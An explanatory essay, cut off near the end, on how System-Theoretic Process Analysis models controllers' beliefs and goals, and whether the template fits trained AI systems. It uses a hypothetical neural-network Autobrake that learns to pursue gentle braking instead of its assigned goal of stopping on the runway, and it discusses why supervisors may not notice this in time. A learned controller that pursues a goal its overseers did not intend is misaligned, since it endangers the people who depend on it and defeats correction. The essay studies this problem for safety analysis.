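# How STPA Models Human Controllers' Goals and Mental Models, and Whether the Template Fits AI

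## How STPA works and what it calls a controller

STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a hazard analysis method for working out how a system could cause harm, preferably before anyone has built it. It came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Leveson (2011) set out the theory and the method in *Engineering a Safer World*, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) wrote a handbook for engineers applying it to real projects. Their examples include aircraft, cars, proton therapy machines and the approval of new drugs.

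STPA uses one template, called a controller, to describe a pilot, braking software and a company's management. A controller issues commands to achieve a goal, receives information about the results, and chooses its next command based on what it believes about the situation. The template fits software that people wrote line by line very well, and fits people less well. Whether it also fits an AI system, whose behaviour comes from training, depends on how fully it can describe a controller's goals as well as its beliefs.

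### Accidents as inadequate control

In traditional hazard analysis, the analyst lists a system's components, works out how each could fail and how likely that is, and combines the results, sometimes into chains of failures that end in an accident. This worked well for electromechanical equipment, whose parts interact in a few known ways. Leveson objects that software has removed many of the physical limits that kept those interactions simple. An accident can now happen even when every part does what its designers specified.

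A 2012 landing in Moscow shows how an accident can happen when controllers have wrong models of what they control. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway, but they are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until sensors indicate that the aircraft is on the ground. A Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not trip, and the reversers stayed locked. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and commanded high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft instead sped up and ended in a highway embankment. Leveson and Thomas ask which component failed, and the answer they intend is plainly that none did. The software had a wrong model of the aircraft's state, and the pilots were wrong about the reversers.

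The accident model behind STPA, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), generalizes from such cases. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) summarizes the model as the claim that accidents come from inadequate control. In STAMP, safety is a property of the whole system and lasts only as long as something enforces certain constraints on how the parts behave. For example, aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart, and the pressure in a deep well must stay below a limit. "Control" covers anything that enforces such constraints, including a mechanical interlock, a maintenance schedule, a regulator, an insurance contract and a person's concern for their own safety. Broken parts still cause accidents in STAMP, but the investigator must also ask why the arrangements for preventing or containing the breakage were not good enough.

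It is hard to tell from the developers' own writings how much better STPA works in practice than older methods. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, but the evidence they cite is presentations at MIT's own workshops. They also relay users' reports that STPA takes two or three orders of magnitude less time and resources, but concede that they have little carefully collected data. These claims deserve some caution, but the controller model does not depend on them, since one can judge it by whether it describes the cases.

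### The control loop

The basic unit in STPA is a feedback loop with six elements, and a home thermostat has all of them. At the bottom is the controlled process, the thing whose state matters, which here is the air in the room. Above it is the controller, the thermostat. The controller contains a process model, which holds its beliefs about the controlled process and the surroundings, such as the current temperature. It also contains a control algorithm, which uses those beliefs and any instructions the controller has received to make a decision. The controller sends the decision down to the process as a control action, such as turning the heating on. A new temperature reading comes back up as feedback and updates the process model, and the loop runs again.

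A stored value of 18 degrees counts as a "belief" here, since the word doesn't imply a mind. For a human controller, Leveson and Thomas call the process model a mental model and the control algorithm operating procedures or decision-making, but they say the basic concept stays the same. Leveson also applies the concept to management. The manager of an oil refinery needs a model of how well the staff have maintained the safety equipment and how well they know their drills, and the head of the parent company needs a less detailed model of all the refineries.

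Real systems stack many such loops. STPA represents them in a control structure, a diagram that places entities with more authority higher on the page, so commands run down and feedback runs up. An entity can therefore be both a controller and a controlled process. An aircraft's automation, for example, commands the engines and control surfaces while taking commands from the flight crew and reporting back to them. The crew, in turn, take instructions from air traffic control and report back to it.

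A downward arrow in the diagram means only that a channel for commands exists. Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing control with obedience, and add that disobedience is sometimes desirable, as when a pilot departs from an instruction in order to keep the flight safe. The model therefore allows for a subordinate that does something other than what it was told, but it does not yet explain why one would.

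### The four steps, on an aircraft's wheel brakes

Leveson and Thomas teach STPA using the example of an airliner's wheel brakes, which have two controllers. One is the Brake System Control Unit, a computer whose Autobrake function applies the brakes after touchdown or when the crew abandon a take-off. The other is the flight crew, who can press the brake pedals and also switch the computer off.

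**Losses and hazards.** The analysis starts from losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system refuse to accept, such as deaths, a wrecked aircraft or a failed mission. The analyst then derives hazards from these losses. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions and that the designers can do something about. For a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a city is not, because the designers can't control the wind. One hazard for the airliner is that it comes too close to other objects on the ground. More specific versions are that it slows down too little after landing, or that it slows down during take-off after passing V1, the decision speed beyond which the crew should no longer abandon the take-off. The analyst inverts a hazard to get a safety constraint,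 which is a condition that must hold to prevent the hazard. For example, the aircraft must decelerate at some minimum rate within a set number of seconds of landing.

Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the control loops, and assigns responsibilities to each controller. These responsibilities determine what information each controller needs, and therefore what feedback the designers must supply. Autobrake has to brake on landing, so its process model must include whether the aircraft has landed, which requires a signal such as weight on the wheels. The crew have to take over if the unit malfunctions, so they need to know when it does, which requires the unit to report its faults to them. Some design flaws show up at this stage, such as a controller with authority over something it cannot observe.

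**Unsafe control actions.** In the third step, the analyst identifies the circumstances in which each command would lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the table gives examples for one command from the automatic unit and two from the crew.

| | Autobrake: brake command | Crew: pedal braking | Crew: switching the unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command is unsafe | No braking during the landing roll, with the unit armed | No braking when Autobrake brakes too little or not at all | Unit left on while the brakes behave abnormally |
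| Giving the command is unsafe | Braking during a normal take-off | Braking during a normal take-off, or with too much or too little pressure | Unit switched off when the aircraft needs anti-skid and the brakes are working normally |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | Braking starts before touchdown and locks the wheels | Unit switched off before Autobrake or anti-skid has finished its work |
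| The command stops too soon or goes on too long | Braking stops before the aircraft is down to taxi speed | Braking stops before a safe taxi speed, or goes on until the aircraft stands still on the runway | Does not apply: flipping a switch has no duration |

Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. This is fairly intuitive, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and any command it gives has a timing and, in some cases, a duration. Wrong amounts and wrong directions (too little braking, or braking harder on one side) belong to the second type.

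They also remark that the analysis treats humans in the same way as other types of component, and without the table's headings it would be difficult to tell which column belonged to the computer. But the columns look alike partly because each entry has to name the true circumstances that make the command unsafe, never what the controller believes about them. "Autobrake brakes during a normal take-off" is a correct entry. "Autobrake brakes when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing" is a mistake, because it mixes the unsafe act with one of its possible causes. By the same rule, a crew that has misread the fault light and a crew that has read it correctly and decided to ignore it belong in the same cell, because the method is designed not to distinguish between them at this step.

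The fourth step of STPA identifies loss scenarios, which describe what could cause a loss. They fall into two types. In the first, the controller gives an unsafe command or doesn't give a necessary one. In the second, the controller gives the right command, but it isn't carried out or doesn't have the intended effect, for example because a valve sticks, hydraulic fluid has leaked, or the brakes grip but the tyres slide on a wet runway.

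Leveson and Thomas give four general causes for the first family. The controller may have physically failed, it may have received an unsafe command from another controller, its control algorithm may be inadequate, or its process model may be inadequate.

They work through the last of these in most detail. Suppose that Autobrake does not brake during the landing roll. One explanation is that its process model shows the aircraft as already stopped. The anti-skid function releases and reapplies the brakes in pulses, so the wheel-speed signal could briefly reach zero while the aircraft is still moving fast. Another explanation is that the process model shows the aircraft as still in the air because no touchdown signal has arrived. The analyst must then explain why the signal did not arrive, since its absence alone gives a designer nothing to fix. The wheels may have been skimming over standing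 water and barely turning, a filter may have delayed the speed reading, or a crosswind landing may have made the sensors disagree, much as in Moscow. If the analysis extends to security, another possible cause is that an attacker forged the signal.

STPA treats the crew the same way. In a scenario that Leveson and Thomas give, the brakes behave abnormally and a fault indication appears in the cockpit, but the crew leave the unit on because the operating procedures never told them to switch it off when that indication appears. The crew hold no false beliefs, but their control algorithm, here a rule that somebody else wrote for them, is flawed.

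In an appendix to the same handbook, Leveson and Thomas are less confident about the single template. They admit that an earlier diagram, which put automated and human controllers into one box, "leaves out important differences", and they offer a more detailed diagram in which the human is the most complex component.

### Right beliefs, wrong aim

Nearly all the accidents that Leveson uses to explain process models involve a false belief. The software of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe, treated a spurious signal from the landing legs as touchdown and shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the ground. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* thought the doors to the car deck were shut when he left the mooring. Leveson says that incorrect process models can usually explain accidents caused by interactions between working components. The exceptions matter more for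 some controllers than for others.

A *learned* controller is one whose behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions. An AI agent built on a large language model is one example, and a neural network trained to brake an aircraft would be another. Its developers choose the data, the training procedure and the measure of success. The procedure then adjusts many numerical parameters until the controller scores well on that measure, so nobody writes the control algorithm down. This fits poorly with the fourth step of STPA, because Leveson and Thomas sort inadequate control algorithms into three categories, all of which start from an algorithm that somebody specified: the implementation departs from the specification, the specification is flawed, or the specification was once adequate and no longer is.

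Consider a hypothetical Autobrake that uses a trained neural network. Its designers assigned it the task of stopping the aircraft within the available runway, but in training they scored it partly on passenger comfort, and nearly all the training runways were long. The aircraft then lands on a short runway. Every sensor works, and the network's internal state correctly represents that the aircraft is down, how fast it is going and how little runway remains. The network still brakes gently, as it always has, because its behaviour is organised around a smooth ride.

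The third step covers this case as too little braking during the landing roll, an entry already in Leveson and Thomas's table. The fourth step, finding the cause, is harder. Nothing has broken, no other controller has sent a bad command, and the process model is accurate, so by elimination the cause must lie in the control algorithm. But classifying it there explains very little. The same category also covers processing delays and gaps in the crew's procedures, which are different problems from a controller that steadily and competently pursues a goal its designers did not ask for.

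The two diagnoses also call for different repairs. A false belief calls for better feedback, and much of STPA's practical advice is about providing it, for example by adding a sensor, making a display clearer, or getting a fault report to the crew in time. The gentle Autobrake already has all the feedback it needs, so a better runway sensor would not change its braking. How the model handles a controller with correct beliefs and the wrong aim depends first on whether the model includes aims at all.

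## Where goals enter the controller model

### Four conditions for control

Leveson, citing Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), lists four conditions that anything must meet to control a process. The first, the goal condition, is that the controller has one or more goals, such as a thermostat's set point of 20 degrees. The controller must also be able to affect the process, which it does through commands (the action condition), and to find out what state the process is in, which it does through feedback (the observability condition). Finally, it must be or contain a model of the process (the model condition).

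The goal is harder to place in the loop. Leveson says that in STAMP the goal is the set of safety constraints each controller must enforce. This describes what the controller ought to achieve but doesn't show where the goal belongs in the diagram. Her drawing of a standard control loop attaches set points to the controller, next to its control algorithms, but in the following chapter she puts a thermostat's set point inside its process model, together with the current temperature. Leveson and Thomas later define the process model as the controller's beliefs, and a target is not a belief. For a thermostat, the placement hardly matters, because if someone sets the dial to 20, the device works towards 20 wherever the diagram shows the set point.

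The model condition has had more theoretical attention. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, traces it to Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their definition of regulation starts from a set Z of all the events that may occur, such as everything that could happen at an airport. A subset G contains the good events, which effective regulation ensures, and a separate set R contains the events in the regulator itself, such as those in the control tower. The theorem therefore treats G as given and describes what a regulator must be like to bring about the events in it. This supports Leveson's emphasis on accurate process models, but it gives no reason to think that an accurate model is enough, since a control tower with an excellent model of the airport could use it to bring about events outside G.

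### Goals in the four steps of STPA

Goals are prominent at the start of STPA. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to ask stakeholders what they value and what their goals are, and to turn each answer into a loss. If an operator's goal is to provide transportation, one loss is the loss of transportation. Each controller's responsibilities ultimately derive from these losses, so Autobrake's responsibility to brake on landing is a goal that people gave it.

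Goals also help the analyst decide who controls whom. Leveson and Thomas write that control "involves making purposeful decisions to achieve goals". A component can send feedback without being aware of any higher-level goal, but a controller always gives a command to achieve something. The goals form a hierarchy that closely follows the control structure. Autobrake has the narrow goal of triggering the brakes when it detects a landing. The crew have wider goals, such as avoiding a rough landing. Air traffic control wants to get as many flights as possible through the airspace, and the crew may not know how their flight contributes to that.

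Goals no longer appear in STPA's fourth step. Its four general causes of an unsafe command cover physical failure, the control algorithm, commands from other controllers and the process model, but not a wrong goal. This omission is a little odd, because Leveson and Thomas hold that every control action serves a goal.

The omission does little harm with conventional software, because programmers write the goal into the code, and if they get it wrong, the analyst will find a faulty specification or implementation. Leveson also recognises that parts of a system can have their own aims. Each drug company tries to maximise its profits, which she calls a legitimate goal, but this will not necessarily produce the safe and effective medicines that society wants. She expects the designer of the larger system to keep local goals from defeating the overall one. This advice is sensible but assumes that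 the designer knows what the local goals are.

### Assigned and pursued goals

A controller's "goal" can mean two things. Its *assigned goal* is what the system's designers give it to achieve. Its *pursued goal* is what its behaviour is actually organised to bring about, which an observer would have to infer from what it does across many situations. *Goal divergence* is a difference between the two. STPA's responsibilities are assigned goals, and the method has no entry for pursued goals.

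A simple formula shows where the difference has its effect:

a = d(b, g)

The controller uses a decision rule d to choose an action a based on its beliefs b and its goal g. STPA's process model corresponds to b, and its control algorithm covers d and g together.

Suppose the hypothetical Autobrake that learned to brake gently has just two settings, gentle braking at 1.5 metres per second squared and firm braking at 3. An aircraft that slows at a steady rate r from speed v stops after v²/(2r) metres, so from 70 metres per second, gentle braking needs about 1,630 metres and firm braking about 820. The assigned goal is to stop on the runway, as gently as the runway allows. The pursued goal is only to stop as gently as possible. Under both goals, the decision rule is to predict the stopping distance for each setting and then choose the setting that best serves the goal.

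With 2,500 metres of runway left, both goals lead to gentle braking, so an observer cannot tell which one the unit is pursuing. With 1,200 metres left, the assigned goal requires firm braking, but the unit is pursuing the other goal and still brakes gently, so the aircraft runs off the end at about 36 metres per second (130 kilometres an hour). The table compares this with two more familiar faults on the same 1,200-metre stretch.

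| Case | Belief about runway left | Decision rule | Goal pursued | Braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1,200 m | Predicts distances correctly | As assigned | Firm | Stops after about 820 m |
| False belief | 2,500 m | Predicts distances correctly | As assigned | Gentle | Overruns |
| Flawed rule | 1,200 m | Predicts distances 30% too short | As assigned | Gentle | Overruns |
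| Goal divergence | 1,200 m | Predicts distances correctly | Gentlest stop | Gentle | Overruns |

The three faulty units give the same command, so a recording of this one landing would not show which fault was present. A correct runway figure would fix the false belief, and a correct distance calculation would fix the flawed rule. The unit with the divergent goal already has both, so neither correction would fix it. More accurate information about the runway surface might even help it find a gentler way to stop.

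If a controller's goal never changes, we can drop g and write a = D(b), where D is a single function from beliefs to actions with the goal built in. STPA does this with its control algorithm. D can fully record what the controller does, but stating the goal separately gives a short description that also predicts behaviour in situations nobody has tried. Suppose only 1,000 metres of runway remain. The unit that underestimates distances predicts that gentle braking would take about 1,140 metres, so it brakes firmly and stops in time. It is dangerous only in a band of intermediate runway lengths. The unit whose goal is a gentle stop brakes gently on this runway and on every shorter one.

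The same example shows why it is important to attribute goals carefully. After the overrun at 1,200 metres, both explanations fitted the evidence, and it took a second landing to tell them apart. A real neural network's behaviour would have many more than two candidate explanations, and some networks may not pursue any goal that anyone could state briefly, in which case D may be all there is to describe.

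### Filing it under the control algorithm

An analyst using unmodified STPA still has to place the gentle Autobrake somewhere in the controller model, and by elimination the control algorithm is the first candidate. Leveson and Thomas say that a controller's choice of action depends on the process model, previous inputs and outputs, and "other factors", which is loose enough to include a goal. But placing the problem in the control algorithm leads an engineer to look for a faulty rule, and probably to write a better rule for the case that went wrong.

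Suppose the engineer adds an instruction to brake firmly whenever less than 1,700 metres remain. This prevents the accident at 1,200 metres. Then an aircraft lands faster, at 80 metres per second, with 1,900 metres left. The new instruction doesn't apply, so the aircraft brakes gently, needs about 2,130 metres to stop, and overruns. Firm braking would have stopped it in about 1,070 metres. Any further instructions the engineer adds will also cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

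The engineer might instead conclude that the algorithm was once adequate but conditions have changed. Leveson gives the example of pacemakers, whose designers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in the doctor's office during programming. The original hazard analysis no longer held once doctors began using pacemakers in children. Following the same reasoning, the airline would restrict Autobrake to runways like those it was trained on. This would be a sound precaution, but it would not change the goal Autobrake pursues.

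### Filing it under an unsafe input from above

The analyst might place the fault one level up, with whoever set the controller's goals. Leveson and Thomas count a manager's assignment of priorities as a form of control. By the same reasoning, developers issue a control action when they choose a training score. A score that rewards passenger comfort too highly is then an unsafe input to Autobrake, and the repair is to change the score.

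STAMP supports this classification well. Leveson argues that people who delegate decisions must explicitly state the criteria those decisions should serve, communicate them downwards, and get feedback on how well the lower levels are doing. She notes that the reports on the losses of a Milstar satellite, the Mars Climate Orbiter and the Mars Polar Lander all identified a poorly managed move from close oversight to looser supervision as a factor. If the developers did reward comfort even when it meant a longer stopping distance, the fault is theirs and this is the right place to record it.

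But the goal can diverge even when the input is correct. Suppose the developers remove comfort from the score and reward only stopping on the runway, but nearly all the training runways are still long. Gentle braking would earn almost the full score, and the network could well settle on it. The analyst could widen "input" to include the choice of training runways, and the engineer would then add short ones. That is probably a better fix than any extra braking rule, but it works only if the analyst can identify something wrong with what the developers supplied.

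If the score and the training runways both look adequate, the analyst has to say that the developers gave a correct command and Autobrake did not carry it out. Autobrake is the controlled process in the developers' control loop. Leveson says that when a controlled process is itself a controller, the flaws in carrying out a command are the ones she has already described for controllers. The analyst therefore returns to the list of reasons for unsafe controller behaviour, which does not include having the wrong goal.

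Leveson writes that a person's values can be treated as inputs to the controller, but that doing so "oversimplifies their role and origin". She is writing about people, whose values don't all come from their supervisors' instructions. The point seems to apply to AI training as well, since what a network learns depends on more than the score its developers specified.

### Filing it under a supervisor's false belief

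The remaining option is to look for the error in the people who were supposed to supervise the automation. Leveson points out that supervisors need a model of how the automation behaves as well as a model of the process, and that gaps in this understanding have contributed to many major accidents. On this view, the important error is the crew's belief that Autobrake would brake as hard as the runway required. The airline and the developers may have believed the same thing after watching Autobrake perform well on long runways.

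The repairs follow from STPA's usual advice about feedback. The engineer could give the crew a display of the predicted stopping point, train them to expect gentle braking, and have the developers test the unit on short runways before anyone relies on it. None of these repairs requires an explanation of what happens inside the network, which is an advantage when nobody has one. They can also be sufficient, because a crew who know that the unit brakes gently and brake manually on short runways will stop safely, even though the unit's goal has not changed.

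The protection this gives depends on how quickly the supervisor can act. In the example with 1,200 metres left, the crew can still stop on the runway if they take over with firm braking within about 12 seconds of Autobrake starting to brake. After that, the aircraft will overrun whatever they do. Twelve seconds may be enough for a crew who have a clear display and are expecting trouble. It is much less likely to be enough for a crew who have seen the unit work perfectly on hundreds of long runways. Many controllers act too fast for a person to intervene.

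These classifications can all apply at once. If the developers rewarded the wrong thing, the network learned it, and the crew didn't know, a thorough analyst would record all three problems and the engineers would fix them all. Even then, the standard categories don't require the analyst to record that the unit was pursuing a smooth ride, which engineers would need to know if they later wanted to install it in a faster aircraft or use it without a crew.

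## How the extensions for human operators model beliefs and choices

No specification contains a pilot's control algorithm, so an analyst who applies STPA to people has to work out why someone would choose to give an unsafe command. Four MIT theses written between 2010 and 2025, all supervised by Leveson, make this easier by adding detail to the model of the human controller. Most of the detail concerns beliefs, but the theses also define the role of goals more clearly than standard STPA does.

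### Goals and the organisation around a person

Stringfellow (2010), in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, objected that existing methods mostly classified human errors and gave engineers little help in designing them out. She instead began by listing five things that must be adequate for a person to control something safely: the goal, the control algorithm, the model of the controlled process, the model of the organisation, and coordination with other decision-makers. The model of the organisation is her addition to STPA. A thermostat does not need one, but an employee who thinks a production target is dangerous needs to know who could change it and whether raising the matter is likely to work.

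Stringfellow defines the control goal as the plan, purpose or set point that the person is trying to achieve, which is close to a pursued goal. The goal may come from a boss or a mission statement, or the person may choose whichever of several goals seems most important at the time. The goal can be inadequate in three ways. The person may not know about a goal that safety requires, achieving the goal may itself break a safety constraint, or the person may rank several goals in the wrong order. The gentle Autobrake fits the second fairly well.

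In one of her examples, hospitals tried to become more cost-effective by taking on more referred patients and filling their operating schedules, but they didn't add the staff and equipment to treat the extra patients. This raised the risk of harm to patients, which made care more expensive. Saving money is an ordinary goal for a hospital, and it became dangerous only because of how the managers pursued it and what they neglected.

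The list of inadequate goals, algorithms and models was of limited use for systems that had not yet had an accident. An engineer could use it to see that a manager might rank goals wrongly, but not to find out what would lead that particular manager to do so. Stringfellow therefore went through accident reports from aviation, energy, manufacturing and medicine, picked out the circumstances that had explained or encouraged each bad decision, and grouped them until new reports added no new groups. The result was nine guidewords: history, pressures, resources, safety culture, tools and interface, communication, training, human cognition, and human physiology. For each controller, the analyst asks how each guideword might undermine the five requirements. "Pressures", for instance, covers deadlines, pay and politics, all of which can change what a person is trying to achieve without anyone assigning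 a new goal.

Stringfellow's main worked example is the loss of a Predator drone near Nogales, Arizona, on a mission for US Customs and Border Protection. One of the inadequate decisions was the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to let Customs and Border Protection fly the drone in national airspace without meeting the usual airworthiness requirement. She suggests which of her requirements the regulator failed to meet, including an adequate process model and an adequate control algorithm, but advises practitioners to skip this step because "we cannot read minds". The evidence often doesn't show whether somebody reasoned well from a false belief or badly from a true one. The overrun at 1,200 metres had the same ambiguity. Her solution is to study the person's circumstances, which engineers can change, and leave the exact fault in the person's thinking undecided. This is a sensible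 way to prevent accidents, but an analyst who follows it may never establish what goal the person had.

### Noticing a signal and finding something to do about it

The standard control loop draws feedback as an arrow into the controller, which doesn't show whether the person has understood the signal. Thornberry, in *Extending the human controller methodology in systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2014), added two categories of cause to the existing human-controller analysis, making five. The first is flawed detection and interpretation of feedback. For example, an operator may miss a warning light or misunderstand it. The second is "inappropriate affordance of action". In ecological psychology, an affordance is something that a person's surroundings give them the opportunity to do. If a control is easy to reach and looks as if it should be pulled, an operator may pull it at the wrong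 moment.

Thornberry also rewrote three of the five categories around process states, which are the properties of the system and its environment that determine whether a command is safe. For an aircraft's brakes, these include whether the aircraft has landed and how much runway remains. Thornberry's test case was the In-Trail Procedure, a proposed airspace manoeuvre that an earlier STPA study had covered. Using the new categories, Thornberry found additional causes and some unsafe control actions that had not been identified before.

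According to Thornberry, the method applies equally well to an automated controller. This is plausible for process states, because a runway is the same length whether a person or a computer is braking. It is less obvious for affordances, because the actions a lever appears to allow depend a good deal on the controller perceiving it.

### Three kinds of belief

By 2017 there had been several attempts to add guidance on human behaviour to STPA, but France, in *Engineering for humans*, judged that none was both easy to use and widely accepted. Analysts using STPA were already supposed to consider how conditions in the system lead to "errors", but they had little help in understanding why people behave as they do. France wanted a model that industry could use and that would give engineers and human factors specialists (who study how human abilities and limits should shape a design) a common way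 to discuss an operator.

The model has three parts, which cover how the operator selects an action, what mental models the operator holds, and how the operator forms and updates them. France separates the mental models into beliefs about the state of the process, how the process behaves, and the environment. A driver using an automated parking system might believe that the system is switched on (state), that it will brake for obstacles (behaviour), and that nobody is standing behind the car (environment). All three beliefs affect whether the driver presses the brake, and any of them could be wrong while the other two are right.

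The right fix for a false belief depends on whether the belief is about state or behaviour. Thomas gives a scenario in which a pilot wrongly believes that both flight directors, the displays that give the pilots steering guidance, are off, and that the autothrottle will "wake up" and add thrust when the aircraft needs it. The belief about the flight directors concerns their present state, and it persists because nothing shows this pilot whether the other pilot's flight director is on. An indicator could fix that. The belief about the autothrottle concerns what the automation will do next. The autothrottle is in a mode called HOLD, and the pilot has no good way to tell whether it will leave that mode until it fails to do so. Displaying the word HOLD more prominently wouldn't help a pilot who misunderstands what HOLD does. That pilot needs better training, a prediction on the display, or an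 autothrottle that behaves as pilots expect.

In the part about updating, the analyst asks where a belief came from and why later evidence did not correct it. A pilot may have learned something false in training, or learned something true that later stopped being true. The feedback may have been missing, or may have arrived while the pilot was attending to something else, which is Thornberry's point about detection.

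The three mental models contain beliefs, and a goal is not a belief, so the operator's goal belongs with the selection of an action. France's aim makes the goal hard to leave out. She wants analysts to understand why unsafe behaviour "may appear appropriate in the operational context", and an action can appear appropriate only in relation to what the person is trying to do. A driver who takes over from the parking system might be trying to protect the paintwork or let a cyclist pass, and an analyst who doesn't ask which will have trouble explaining the driver's choice.

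France used the method to compare how four automated parking designs, with different levels of automation, would affect the driver's behaviour. The comparison is useful because more automation removes some of the driver's tasks but also gives the driver more to know, and possibly get wrong, about what the car is doing and will do.

### Air France 447

In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) demonstrated the extension on a pilot's control of pitch, the angle of the aircraft's nose, during recovery from a stall. They took their scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. According to *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure* (2016), the pitot tubes, used to measure airspeed, froze in bad weather and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, then stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board.

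An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The unsafe control action is therefore a nose-up command when the aircraft is stalled or about to stall. The analyst then uses France's model to work through several possible explanations for that command.

The first candidate is a false belief about the aircraft's state. Human Factors 101's *Air France Flight 447* recounts that the crew never mentioned the stall warning and did not appear to realise that they had stalled. A pilot who doesn't know that the aircraft has stalled has no reason to begin a stall recovery. The crew may also have had a false belief about the aircraft's behaviour. The A330's computers normally stop a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall, but they drop this protection when they lose reliable speed data. A pilot who still counted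 on it would expect pulling back to be safe. A false belief about the environment is possible too, because a crew flying through a storm could easily blame shaking and noise on the weather.

The analyst then asks why these beliefs persisted. The stall warning sounded, but it was designed to stop when the measured airspeed was too low for the computers to treat as valid. Lowering the nose could make the reading valid again and restart the warning. A pilot who took the warning as a response to their latest input would then wrongly conclude that lowering the nose was a mistake.

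The last step is action selection. Suppose the pilot's immediate goal was to stop losing height. Pulling the nose up is a natural way to do that in an aircraft that hasn't stalled. Habit may also have contributed. A simplified STPA scenario from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) has much the same unsafe control action, in which the pilot flying gives pitch-up commands at low airspeed. It puts "learned procedures" in a box beside the pilot's mental model. A pilot who had practised recoveries mainly at low altitude, where losing height is dangerous, might respond the same way at cruising altitude.

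Nobody can now ask the pilots which of these explanations is right, and several may be. Preventing similar accidents doesn't depend much on knowing which, because each explanation points to something a manufacturer or an airline could change, such as the logic of the warning, the display of lost protections, or training at high altitude. *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure* similarly argues that investigators should examine the whole system rather than concentrate on the crew's lack of awareness.

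In all of these explanations, the analyst also assumes without evidence that the pilots wanted to keep the aircraft flying. The analyst is surely right to do so, since the pilots were on board. The interesting uncertainty was about the pilots' beliefs, which France's model covers in the most detail.

### The designer's model and the operator's model

The stall warning's logic presumably made sense to an engineer deciding which speed readings to trust. Leveson explains such gaps more generally by distinguishing the designer's model of a system, the operator's model and the actual system. The designer's model is an idealised one, formed before the system is built. The actual system differs from it from the start because of variations in manufacturing, and drifts further as people maintain it, modify it and use it in new ways. Operators start with training and manuals that reflect the designer's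 model, then revise their own model through experience with the actual system.

An operator who disagrees with the manual may therefore have the more accurate model. An analyst who checks an operator's beliefs only against the design documents could easily record a correct belief as false. The analyst needs to compare the operator's model, the designer's model and the actual system, and may find that the designer's model should be corrected.

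Operators also have to find out how the system has changed, and sometimes they can only do so by trying something. For example, a nurse whose equipment goes dark might switch on a light in another room to see whether the power is out. That test is harmless, but a controller reasoning in much the same way might test a system with a command that happens to be unsafe in its current state. Leveson notes that when such experiments go wrong, they can look like unacceptable mistakes in hindsight, even if they were reasonable at the time.

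### A place for the current goal

The most recent of the four theses, Harrington's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), builds on France's model of an operator and extends the analysis to managers, regulators and organisations. Harrington cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Analysts had examined the aircraft's components and the pilots had trained extensively, but there was minimal safety analysis of the management structure that chose to deal with a known design flaw by changing the automation instead of the aircraft. Harrington also wanted a process that engineers without human factors training could follow, since most engineers have little of it.

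She starts from a generic controller model that Thomas published in 2024. It has six components: the controller's responsibilities, its decision-making algorithm, its process model, the way it updates that model, its current state, and its inputs from elsewhere. The current state determines how a machine responds to an input. For example, a vending machine in its "unpaid" state ignores a button that would release a snack in its "paid" state.

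For people, Harrington replaces the current state with the current goal. She argues that humans have no useful equivalent of a machine's states beyond being conscious or unconscious, and that their response to an input changes with what they are trying to achieve. A clinician who wants to cut costs may choose a different treatment from one who wants to stay on good terms with a drug company, even if the same patient tells them both the same things. In the earlier notation, the two clinicians have the same b but different g, so a can differ too. Standard STPA does not separate b from g, and Harrington does so only for human controllers.

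The model feeds into four classes of scenario, also from Thomas, which split each of STPA's two types of loss scenario in two. Class one covers unsafe commands given despite correct feedback, including those from a controller with accurate information but the wrong aim. Class two covers unsafe commands given when the feedback didn't adequately show the true situation. Class three covers safe commands that go wrong on the way to the process, and class four covers safe commands that go wrong after they arrive.

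Harrington then supplies 113 prompts, which are sentences with blanks for details such as the controller, the command and the context. There are 46 for class one, 33 for class two, and 17 for each of the others. Ten of the prompts are listed under goals. In one, the controller's goal conflicts with the system's goal because of some context. An analyst could use this prompt for the gentle Autobrake, with the short runway as the context. Other prompts describe a controller who misreads an order because they have the wrong goal in mind, or whose feedback isn't enough to make them switch goals when they should.

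Her examples show how a reasonable instruction can give a subordinate the wrong goal. Hospital managers who want clinicians to miss fewer critical laboratory results require them to acknowledge every result within an hour. Clinicians who want to avoid a reprimand get into the habit of acknowledging results before looking at them properly. The managers see prompt acknowledgements and have no reason to think anything is wrong.

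### One late decision by a regulator

Harrington tried the prompts on medical tests that people use at home, such as pregnancy tests and blood glucose monitors. She took the hazards, most of the control structure and many of the unsafe control actions from an earlier STPA study of the same system. In one of these actions, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is too late in ordering a manufacturer to correct a problem after a device has given a series of inappropriate results. Filling in the blanks produced 113 possible explanations, which she refined with help from subject experts and further research. The table gives five that she developed in full.

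| What the prompt suggests | The resulting scenario |
|---|---|
| The system changed but the controller's mental model did not | Patients under pressure to get a certain result find and publicise ways to obtain it, and the FDA may have no feedback on how people use the tests |
| The controller ignores feedback because incentives favour another measure | After signals from the federal government to be less punitive, the FDA concentrates on approving new devices |
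| A superior ordered the unsafe action, and questioning earlier orders went badly | The government tells the FDA not to act, and the FDA complies so that it can continue its other work |
| The feedback fits several situations, so the controller waits to learn more | Every test gives some wrong results, so the FDA investigates further while more faulty tests reach the market |
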